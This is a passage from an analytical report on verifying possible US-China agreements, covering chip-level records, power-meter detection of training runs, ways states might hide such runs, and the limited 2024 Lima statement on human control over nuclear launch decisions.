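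Shavit's answer was to make the developer keep records and to make some of the records hard to fake. The procedure has five steps.

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model then in the chip's memory, and stores a short digital fingerprint of the copy where the owner can't alter it.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
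3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer must produce the training record that explains it.
5. Inspectors re-run parts of that record and see whether they get roughly the same result.

Re-running everything would take as much computing as the original training, so the inspectors re-run only samples. They could learn from a genuine record how much computing the run used and what data went into it. A developer might still fabricate a record of a run that never happened, and Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further tests to catch such fakes.

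No developer would hand these records to a rival government. Harack and colleagues suggest re-running the recorded work in a neutral data centre, preferably in a third country. Both sides would inspect the centre beforehand, and nothing could enter or leave without the consent of both. The inspectors would learn whether the run had followed the rule and very little else.

The design also relies on chips to report accurately on how their owners use them, which is hard to ensure when the owner may be a government with skilled hackers and ample time. Baker and colleagues found the record of hardware security mixed at best and doubted that the current and next generations of AI chips would be secure enough. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The researchers saw more promise in separate devices that inspectors could add to existing data centres, such as taps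 on the network cables between chips and meters on the power supply.

A power meter can reveal training because the chips work in a shared cycle that repeats about once a second. They draw a lot of power while they calculate, then less while they pause to exchange results. Chips that answer users' requests have no such shared cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that tracks the cycle as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm in 1% of cases. The meter sits outside the operator's control and needs to take only two readings a second.

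They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one worked, and it involved widely varying how much work the chips did in each cycle. This concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale experiments, it also raised the computing needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated power readings, and the pattern in a real data centre may be less clear. The meter also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would set it off.

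Employees are the other source of evidence. Large AI projects have hundreds of them, and OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors. Under the whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues describe, employees could privately see some of what their employer had declared, and they would meet inspectors in person at regular intervals so that no government could simply cut off contact. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three informants at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million.

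Inspectors could also interview staff who do not want to inform on anyone, and check their answers for inconsistencies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) lists the technicians who maintain the air conditioning among the people worth interviewing.

Nobody knows how well any of this would work in a country that punishes leaks severely. A government could restrict a secret project to a few people it had vetted and was watching. The government would need fewer of these people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

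### One training run, worked through

Suppose that the two governments had agreed to declare every run above 10²⁵ operations, and that one of them secretly began a run of 10²⁶. Wasil and colleagues put the largest models of 2024 at about 10²⁵, so this would have been ten times larger. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100, but in practice achieves 40% of that. The rest is arithmetic:

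- One chip performs 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.
- The run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days.
- To finish in 100 days, the developer needs about 29,000 chips.
- At 10 megawatts for every 10,000 chips, they draw about 29 megawatts, or roughly 70 gigawatt-hours over the whole run.

If the government put up a new building for the purpose and did not disguise it, satellites should find it. At 29 megawatts, it would be well above the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The images would show a large data centre missing from the declarations, which would be enough to justify a question, but they would not show that it was training anything.

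A more careful government would hide the run in a data centre it had already declared. If the site held 100,000 chips, the secret run would use about 29,000 of them, and the site would look the same from above. A meter on the main power supply might not reveal the run either. In the facilities that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, the suspect job took nine-tenths of the computing power. A smaller share could be harder to detect, so inspectors might need a meter for each hall or row of racks. They could also ask the operator to account for all 100,000 chips. The operator would then have to invent work for the 29,000, and its account would have to hold up when part of that work was re-run.

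Shavit's random inspections would work surprisingly well here. If the country has a million chips, all with the recording software, then 2.9% of them are in the secret run. Shavit proposed that each chip save a copy about once every ten days on average, so over a month about 95% of the chips in the run would have saved at least one. A chip picked at random therefore has a 2.75% chance of holding evidence. The chance that *n* randomly picked chips all hold no evidence is (1 − 0.0275)ⁿ, which falls to 10% when *n* is 83. Inspectors who checked 83 of the million chips would have a 90% chance of finding the run, provided that it had already passed the limit, which it would do on the tenth day.

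Inspectors would need to check about 840 chips in a country that had ten million. Shavit estimated that catching training runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. That estimate assumed that the world had ten million chips, about half the number Epoch AI has since counted, and that the chips had recording software nobody could disable.

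All of these methods would sometimes raise false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at one in a thousand over a day's readings. At that rate, meters on 100 data centres would produce a false alarm about every ten days. The two governments would need a procedure for handling these alarms. Baker and colleagues sketch one that starts with a request for clarification and moves on to a focused investigation, closer monitoring and a temporary shutdown of the chips in question.

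### What would slip through

The simplest way to avoid notice is to spread the work out. Four sites with about 7,200 chips each would draw around 7 megawatts apiece, too little for satellites to detect reliably. The developer could also use a single site with 9,000 chips and train for 322 days. Training across several sites has some drawbacks, but Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that these will become small. Informants would still help, and so would a registry, since someone has to acquire the chips however widely they are scattered.

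Deliberate concealment makes verification harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 29,000-chip run. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether underwater data centres could be detected. Baker and colleagues point out that very few companies know how to build one, so a government that hired such a company would increase the number of people who might reveal the site.

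Developers can also change a model after the main training run by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a narrow task, or by letting it use more computing power on each answer. Either may make the model more dangerous without a second large run. Scher and colleagues proposed a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations for later training to address this. But 29 chips running at 40% of their capacity could perform that many operations in 100 days, and no satellite would find them. Shavit adds that once someone has copied a finished model, the copies can run undetected on consumer hardware.

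Better algorithms would make any fixed limit less effective over time. If researchers could get the same capabilities from a tenth of the computing, the run would need 2,900 chips and about 3 megawatts, and it would no longer exceed the 10²⁵ limit. The two governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to watch far more sites, most of them harmless. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to keep track of the most advanced models for long enough to prepare defences. Restrictions on the research itself would be harder to check, because ideas are much easier to hide than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check them.

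Secret military sites are the hardest case politically. Exempting them would give each government an obvious place to put a forbidden run, but covering them would bring foreign inspectors or their devices into places that most of the host's own officials can't enter. Harack and colleagues recommend that states keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that a later inspection would expose less. They also suggest research into data centres in containers, which a military could submit for checking and then move to an undisclosed location.

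### What was possible in 2024 and what is possible now

When the delegations met in May 2024, they could have drawn on Shavit's paper, which offered a high-level design and a list of unsolved problems. The survey by Wasil and colleagues came out that August. Scher and Thiergart published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* in November 2024, the month of the Lima meeting. They judged that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but argued that physical inspections could often replace them.

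Those inspections don't need advanced technology. With the tools of 2024, the two governments could have exchanged lists of large data centres, promised to notify each other of large training runs, compared the lists with satellite images and let inspectors count chips. They would have had a fair chance of noticing a big undeclared data centre, but little chance of knowing what went on inside a declared one. Even a partial arrangement like this would have met the first of the three tests, a defined obligation, and partly met the second, an observable breach.

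The 2025 studies were more specific about what was missing. Baker and colleagues said whistleblower programmes were ready to implement, but expected that cheaters could evade the methods based on chips, network taps and sensors until researchers had made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues estimated what states could verify immediately and after five years of serious effort.

| Type of agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
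|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

By one estimate, engineers might build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of concentrated work. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock of chips.

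Since then researchers have built and tested some of the pieces. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a fast probe around the power cables of a single chip and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson and colleagues simulated placing the meter at the edge of the building instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record all traffic in and out of a cluster, which is still a schematic design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no prototype exists of a system that would let a large run start only after several parties had approved it cryptographically.

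Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China could do without this engineering by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Such auditors would learn more about a declared training run than they could from any power meter. But they might also learn how to build the model, and they would not be present at undeclared data centres. In Geneva, the United States had ruled out even joint research on frontier AI, so this kind of access was a long way off.

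The five-year estimate from Harack and colleagues assumes a serious effort and runs from the start of that effort. If the two governments had started the month after the Geneva talks, they would now be about halfway through.

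## Lima, November 2024: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons

While the AI dialogue stalled, the Biden administration was seeking a narrower promise from China that humans, never machines, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed something close to this in Lima on 16 November 2024. The version China accepted covered much less than the United States' own pledge, made more than two years earlier.

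### The American pledges

In January 2022 the leaders of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China and Russia, issued the statement against nuclear war that Trump, Xi and Putin would reaffirm in Shenzhen. In July the other three, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, went further in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the treaty. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons, and described this as long-standing policy.

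The United States repeated the promise on its own behalf in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the main public statement of American nuclear policy. The review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It listed this commitment alongside other protections against mistaken or unauthorised launches, such as redundant sensors and procedures that give the president time to think.

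The pledges covered the whole process from a radar signal to a launch, because informing a decision includes detecting an attack and telling the president about it, and executing one includes sending the order to the launch crews. They also applied to any kind of machine, since neither mentioned AI.

Two days before the Woodside summit, Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained at the United Nations why Washington had dropped the pledge from its political declaration on military AI. According to the Lawfare analysis *Too Much Too Soon*, she said many governments had welcomed the pledge, but the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion.

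Lawfare also suggested two reasons China was holding back. The United States had already committed itself to human control, so it had nothing left to offer in exchange for a Chinese promise. Negotiators also tend to value a proposal less when a rival makes it, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation. By this reasoning, Chinese officials might have distrusted an American request to endorse human control even if they thought it was a good idea.

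No formal talks on AI in nuclear command came out of Woodside. Biden's aides told the *New York Times* that Sullivan would keep discussing the matter with Wang Yi.

### A year of Chinese refusals

The two governments had an official forum for nuclear questions, but it met only once. On 6 November 2023 Sun Xiaobo, who ran arms control at China's foreign ministry, met Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, in Washington. *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) describes it as the first such meeting in nearly five years. The Americans asked China to be more open about its nuclear forces, which the Pentagon expected to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. A senior American official said afterwards that the Chinese had told them nothing new. The two sides reached no specific result and set no date for another meeting, though Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside that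 the consultations should continue.

On 2 May 2024 the State Department made its request to China in public. A journalist in Asia asked Paul Dean, a senior arms control official, about human decision-making in an age of fast cyberattacks. Dean wasn't sure the question was about nuclear weapons, but he said that the United States would never leave a decision on nuclear use to AI and had publicly committed to this with Britain and France. He added, "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation" (U.S. State Department, *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean*, 2024).

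Dean's summary mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, leaving out the actions that inform it or carry it out, which the 2022 pledge also covered. He was answering off the cuff and may not have meant to narrow the pledge. But news reports such as The Japan Times (2024) described the request in his terms, and the Lima sentence later had the same narrow scope.

On 17 July Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced that China would hold off on a new round of nuclear consultations. The ministry said American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages that Washington had announced since December, worth just over $1 billion in total. The State Department replied that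 linking the talks to the arms sales "undermines strategic stability".

Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks the arms sales were only part of the reason. Kulacki (2024) notes in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* that Lin also referred to other American behaviour that had damaged trust. Chinese officials had apparently left the November meeting with no sign that Washington would stop treating China as a strategic competitor. An unofficial meeting in Shanghai in March 2024 then left Chinese experts discouraged, and one who had attended such meetings for years said he had "lost heart". Senior officials received summaries of the experts' views, and Kulacki considers it highly likely that these influenced the suspension. On either explanation, China suspended the nuclear consultations because of its wider quarrel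 with the United States rather than a dispute about nuclear command.

China turned down another chance to endorse human control at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September. Of the 96 countries represented, 61 endorsed a document called the Blueprint for Action, and China was among 30 that did not, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024). The document's nuclear clause, quoted in a report by the news agency AFP that Fortune (2024) carried, closely followed the wording of the 2022 pledge and called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning nuclear use.

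China may have refused the Seoul blueprint for reasons other than its nuclear clause. The blueprint covered military AI in general, and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) describes provisions on risk assessment and on human involvement in developing and using AI across the armed forces. But GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* notes that the White House had already disclosed a Chinese refusal to commit itself on AI and nuclear weapons, so the nuclear clause probably made China less willing to accept the blueprint.

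In October Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. According to *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024), it explicitly prohibited using AI to get around the existing protocols for launching nuclear weapons. The memorandum was an instruction to the American government, which had by then promised several times to do what it was asking China to do.

### The sentence in two languages

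The White House published its readout on the day of the Lima meeting. According to the readout, "The two leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...". In the sentence before this, they affirmed the need to address the risks of AI and make it safer, and in the sentence after, they stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

Xinhua, China's state news agency, distributed the Chinese readout. The readout's nuclear clause is 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, which means "should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Grammatically, it could also mean "should uphold the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", which would imply that the two countries had already made that decision elsewhere. The foreign ministry's English translation supports the first reading.

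That translation appeared in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Less than four hours later, the ministry posted a second English account by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which is closer to the American text.

| Account | Words introducing human control | Mentions a need to address AI risks? | Urges caution on military AI? |
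|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | "affirmed the need" | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese readout, in Chinese | The presidents believed (认为) that they "should" (应) | No | No |
| Chinese readout, in English | "stressed the need" | No | No |
| Chinese spokesperson's overview, in English | "affirmed the need" | Yes | Yes |

The verbs differ slightly in tone. Affirming a need confirms a view one may already hold, stressing it adds weight, and the Chinese original only reports an opinion about what should happen. None of them is a promise, so no version is much stronger than another. The missing sentences are a bigger difference. A Chinese reader who saw only the main readout would learn that the presidents wanted cooperation on AI and human control of nuclear decisions, but not that they had acknowledged AI's risks or called for care with military AI.

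The two accounts are still far closer to each other than those from Woodside or Geneva. Both governments published the nuclear commitment in nearly the same words, and the Chinese spokesperson listed it among the meeting's "common understandings." The two sides had evidently agreed on the wording beforehand, but they did not sign a common text, so Sullivan was using the term loosely when he later called it a joint statement.

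None of the four accounts mentions AI in the nuclear clause itself. Xinhua's short English item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), added the contrast "human control, instead of AI". *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, Reuters, 2024) explained the clause in the same way. The presidents surely had this contrast in mind, but the official wording is broader, because a simple automatic trigger with no AI in it would also take the decision away from humans.

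### Sullivan's briefing

Jake Sullivan briefed reporters in Lima after the meeting. According to the White House transcript, he called the statement "an important step forward" on AI safety and risk and said the two countries had never made it before. Most of his later answers were more modest.

A reporter asked how imminent the threat was and what the agreement would look like in practice. Sullivan replied that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there", and that human control was a straightforward principle to start with. He did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried more about the long term, when two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces".

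Another reporter said China had refused a similar commitment in Seoul two months earlier, and asked whether its position had changed and whether Sullivan's talk of reducing nuclear risk meant arms control. Sullivan said he could not speak for Chinese decision-making. He explained that arms control deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction covers the practices countries use to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He added, "I'm not projecting that there will be further steps." He thought nuclear powers had an obligation to work towards them, but said China would have to choose whether to do so.

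When a reporter pressed Sullivan on whether China had changed its position, he did not say directly. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said. "We had this agreement today."

Someone then asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who had won the presidential election eleven days earlier, would implement the AI agreement or anything else from the meeting. "No, obviously not," he answered, adding that the new administration would make its own decisions. It is unclear what implementing the agreement would have involved, because Sullivan had described no action for Trump's officials to take.

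### What the words cover

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 pledge also covered what comes before and after it. Suppose a country let software judge, without human review, whether a radar track was a missile, and then recommend a response to the president, who would have a few minutes to accept or reject it. This would break the 2022 pledge, because no human took part in informing the decision, but the country could plausibly claim to be keeping to the Lima sentence, because the president still decided.

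The Lima wording does not cover warning systems or advice to leaders, two of the main routes by which AI could enter nuclear command. It also leaves out the steps after the decision, such as transmitting the order and choosing when to stop. The Nuclear Posture Review had mentioned decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it.

The Lima statement also doesn't mention cyberattacks on nuclear command. A president could lose control of the decision if an enemy fed false data into the warning system or cut the links to the missile crews. The 2022 pledge did not cover such attacks either, since it dealt only with how its three signatories ran their own forces. In Lima, Biden raised Chinese cyberattacks on American civilian infrastructure, and Xi replied that there was no evidence for them. But neither government reported any discussion of keeping hackers out of nuclear systems.

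The presidents also left "human control" undefined. An officer who has ten seconds to approve whatever appears on a screen has some control. A leader who orders in peacetime that missiles should launch automatically if the capital is destroyed arguably does too, since a human chose the rule. An American lawyer and a Chinese one could both accept the Lima sentence but disagree about whether either case meets it. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, warned that if the two countries sought a formal agreement, they would still have to work out details such as the definition of autonomy.

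The sentence is weak even where its scope is clear. The three Western governments had written in 2022 that they "will maintain" human control over their own weapons. In Lima the presidents affirmed only the need to maintain it, without stating who should do so. The word "maintain" implies that humans are already in control in both countries. Anyone can compare that implication with the US posture review, but China had published no similar commitment before Lima, so its readout contained an assurance about arrangements China had not described.

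### Whether the statement was worth anything

Even before Woodside, people who followed the negotiations doubted the value of a deal on AI and nuclear command. Joe Wang, who had worked at the State Department and the National Security Council, told Breaking Defense in November 2023 that any agreement with China was "gonna be low-hanging fruit". Experts interviewed by the publication considered nuclear command a likely subject for an agreement. Lawfare's point that the United States would not have to give anything up supports the same view, at least for the American side. Sullivan conceded in Lima that nobody was about to give AI control of the weapons, and if neither government planned to, the statement required no concession from either.

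Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, grants that it would be hard to find a reasonable person who wanted AI in control of nuclear weapons, but argues that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and agreeing with Washington would separate China from Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. The sentence on human control took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan considers it significant because it showed that the two leading AI powers could manage a risk together while competing.

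He helped negotiate the sentence and has every reason to think well of it, but the record supports much of what he writes. China had passed up the chance at Woodside, shut down the nuclear consultations and declined the Seoul blueprint. WUTC's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, confirms that China had never made such a statement before. Nover called it "a big victory" for Biden. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found it the only notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the Woodside readout.

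Wang and Sullivan are talking about different kinds of sacrifice. A year of negotiation and some friction with Moscow were diplomatic sacrifices, and China seems to have made them. There is no sign that either country made a military sacrifice by cancelling a system, changing a procedure or dropping a plan. Military sacrifices are what count in judging whether nuclear weapons became safer in November 2024, so the sceptics have the better argument on that question. The length of the negotiation mostly shows how little the two governments trusted each other, since governments can spend a year negotiating a sentence that requires nothing of them.

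The sentence might still be useful later. Military planners may propose automating part of the nuclear decision because AI has become faster and more reliable than any officer. An official in Beijing who opposed them could point out that Xi had publicly endorsed human control. American diplomats could quote China's own readout back to it, which they couldn't do before Lima. Dean had described human control as a "norm of responsible behavior", and norms often start with statements that were easy to make. This argument depends on governments repeating the statement and building on it. After Lima, Reuters reported that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow, according to VOV World (2024). The statement did return in 2026, though repetition alone would not make it more precise.

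### Applying the three tests

Lima does a little better than Woodside on the first test, a defined obligation, because at least one act would clearly break it. That act is a machine launching a nuclear missile without any person having chosen the launch or the rule behind it. The wording doesn't define what counts as human control in the cases between that extreme and a president deliberating with a full staff, which include nearly every realistic use of AI.

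The Lima statement fails the second test, which requires an observable sign of a breach. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so in peacetime there are no launch decisions to examine. A breach would consist of software and standing orders inside either country's most closely guarded system. American satellites can count Chinese missile silos, but they can't show who or what is authorised to fire the missiles. Even after a launch, the country under attack would have no way to tell whether a person had ordered it.

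The two governments also did not agree on a procedure for settling doubts. In their readouts, both praised open channels of communication in general terms, and the American readout mentioned regular talks between the two defence ministries. An official with doubts could have raised them in those talks, but the other side could have answered however it chose. The arms control consultation between Sun and Stewart was the natural place to raise them, but China had suspended it four months earlier. At the Lima meeting, Xi told Biden that countries should match their words with actions, and complained that the United States said one thing and did another. But neither president had any way to show the other that his country was doing what he said about nuclear command.

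## What checking human control over nuclear use would require

A country that wanted to prove that humans controlled its nuclear weapons would first have to explain which tasks it had given to AI. AI could help detect an attack, recommend a response, or order a launch by itself. The Lima sentence, on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, forbids only the last of these, but all three can look much the same from outside.

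### Warning, advice and launch

A warning system sorts readings from radars and satellites and reports whether something looks like an incoming missile. Officers then decide whether to believe it. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had to make this choice in 1983, when a computerised system reported an American launch. He correctly judged that the alarm was false and didn't alert his superiors, as Keating recounts in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (2026).

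An advisory system would help with the next step by showing the leader possible responses, with the likely military effect and civilian deaths for each, and perhaps recommending one. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues for such a tool on the grounds that a president who learns of an attack may have only a few minutes to respond, and software could help him compare the options more carefully than he can now. The article acknowledges that he might still choose worse than he would with experienced advisers and a day to think.

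An automated launch system would send the order itself once certain conditions were met, such as several nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the capital. According to an article on the military affairs website War on the Rocks, a government might want one because a leader who has handed the decision to a computer can't back down, which makes the threat to retaliate more credible. The article also points out the danger of a false alarm, which early warning systems gave several times during the Cold War.

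The Lima sentence forbids an AI system that launches nuclear weapons, or at least one that does so without any human instruction. It permits warning and advisory systems, because a person still makes the final choice. Even specialists tend to read more into it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired American general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, cites Lima as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch, although the two presidents did not mention execution.

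All three systems would run on similar computers, use data from the same radars and sit in the same bunkers. An advisory system that picks targets and drafts an order for the leader's approval already performs most of the steps of a launch system. To convert it, a programmer would only have to let the software send the order without approval. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a working paper for an academic group called the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, similarly warned that making an armed drone fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

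Nuclear forces do have more obstacles to automated launch. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes how nuclear states authenticate orders with cryptographic codes and sometimes require more than one party to commit the force. An automated launch system would therefore need valid codes. But a government that wanted such a system could supply them, and a crew that received a properly authenticated order could not tell whether a person had sent it.

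### AI in American and Chinese nuclear forces

The fullest public survey is *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), by Lora Saalman of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It draws on official documents, technical journals, company contracts and press reports. None of the American or Chinese uses of AI in its summary involves a machine ordering a launch.

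The United States publishes much more than China. Its documents indicate that AI is doing, or may be doing, supporting jobs such as diagnosing faults in nuclear communications equipment, planning the maintenance of B-52 bombers and helping to manage the warhead stockpile. The national laboratories that design the warheads use OpenAI's models. These jobs matter, but they are far removed from the decision to launch.

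General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces, described plans that come closer to it. He told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of bridging the gap towards adopting AI in the architecture of nuclear systems, which suggests much of this work had yet to be done. Cotton promised that AI would stay subordinate to human authority and repeated, almost word for word, the 2022 pledge to keep a human in the loop. The Trump administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, so Saalman finds it unclear whether the pledge is still policy, though nobody has explicitly withdrawn it.

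For China, Saalman had to rely much more on outside analysts and technical publications. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 says that the country is building up its strategic early warning and its command and control, but gives few details. A report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre, concluded that launch orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body, to the launch units. Saalman also lists several AI projects that could feed a warning or advisory system:

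- A state-owned aerospace company began work in 2015 on using deep learning to recognise targets and on combining data from several radars.
- The air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the course of hypersonic missiles.
- The army has bought a commercial machine-learning platform for decision-making and modelling.

Most of these projects serve the armed forces in general, and the evidence for AI in nuclear weapons specifically is weaker than it first appears. Saalman's summary says that China has integrated AI-related functions such as precision guidance into the DF-26 missile. But the detailed chapter makes only informed guesses about where AI would be useful, saying that AI pattern recognition "would" improve the missile's precision and that China's bombers "may" have some AI on board.

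China's stated policy has also become vaguer since Lima. The November 2025 white paper calls for human control over "all relevant weapons systems" and does not single out nuclear ones. Saalman adds that China has never made clear what it means by human control.

Some analysts consider the worry overblown. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an American leader who proposed putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons would soon lose power, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up important decisions. It cites China's "Chairman Responsibility System", which reserves command for one man. This is a good reason to doubt that a leader would adopt an AI launch system in normal times, but it is weaker for a leader who expects to die in the first minutes of a war. He might rather have a machine retaliate after his death than give a general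 launch authority that could be used while he was alive.

The argument also doesn't apply to warning and advisory systems, which both countries seem likely to adopt. Scholars at CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, call a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and recommend that the two governments agree on red lines. Under such red lines, an inspector would have to distinguish a forbidden launch system from permitted systems that closely resembled it.

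### Why satellites cannot see it

Satellites can count missile silos and photograph a new radar or the construction of a command bunker because these are large physical structures. But human control depends on software, written procedures and how officers have learned to behave under pressure. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the military consequences of AI depend more on organisations than on any one model. An army benefits from new technology by building it into training, doctrine and routine, none of which is visible from orbit.

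Electronic intercepts would not help much more. Even if American intelligence intercepted and decoded a Chinese launch order during an exercise, the order would probably look the same whether a person or a program had sent it, because the crews have to recognise it either way. A reply within two seconds of a simulated attack would suggest automation, but a programmer could hide this by adding a delay.

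A spy or a hacker could find out more. A defector from the right office might know exactly what the software could do, but the government that received the information could rarely show it to the other side without exposing its source. Hacking into the other country's nuclear command network to read the software would be more dangerous, because the defenders could not be sure that the intruder only wanted to read it and might conclude that an attack was about to begin.

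*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a separate summary of Gubrud and Altmann's proposal, predicts that national intelligence would reveal any forbidden activity big enough to be a serious strategic threat. This is plausible for a fleet of autonomous drones, which someone has to build, test and store. It is less plausible for a nuclear launch system, because a few dozen programmers in one building could write one capable of starting a nuclear war.

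It may not be clear which software is part of the nuclear command system. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* reports that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. The association warns that an attack on the conventional part could then look like an attack on the nuclear part. Integration would also make it harder to define what an inspection should cover. A Chinese observer who learned that AI was recommending targets on an American command network would not know whether the targets were for nuclear missiles.

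### From a definition to an inspection

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) proposes five principles for using AI responsibly in nuclear forces. One is to recognise how hard international agreements on the subject are to verify. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) nevertheless argues that governments must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Governments could begin in several ways, but militaries would be less willing to accept those that reveal more.

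The least demanding requirement is a shared definition. Experts convened by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. They found early on that they had no common definitions of key terms, according to a transcript from Brookings (2025). In response, the American and Chinese teams each wrote a glossary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the aim was for each team to understand precisely what the other meant. Separate glossaries are enough for talks, but an inspector would need one definition that both governments accepted.

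American officials would first have to settle some arguments of their own. Saalman notes that the United States speaks of "human control" over nuclear weapons but asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over conventional ones. A missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead does not fit neatly under either standard. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the conventional rule, also dislikes the word "loop" because it wrongly implies that someone supervises a weapon all the way to its target.

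A usable definition might require that a named person decide on each launch, that this person have some information that does not come from the software recommending the launch, and that nothing launch if the person does nothing. Gubrud and Altmann wanted a stricter rule for drones, under which a commander must be able to judge a target without relying on a machine to process the raw data. That rule would be impossible to follow for nuclear warning, because nobody can read a raw radar signal.

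Any later check would need a definition of human control to measure against, but the definition alone would prove nothing about how either country behaved. Negotiating it would expose few secrets, although a negotiator who objected strongly to a particular phrase might reveal something. A government could cheat by accepting the text and ignoring it, or by giving its leader ten seconds to press a button.

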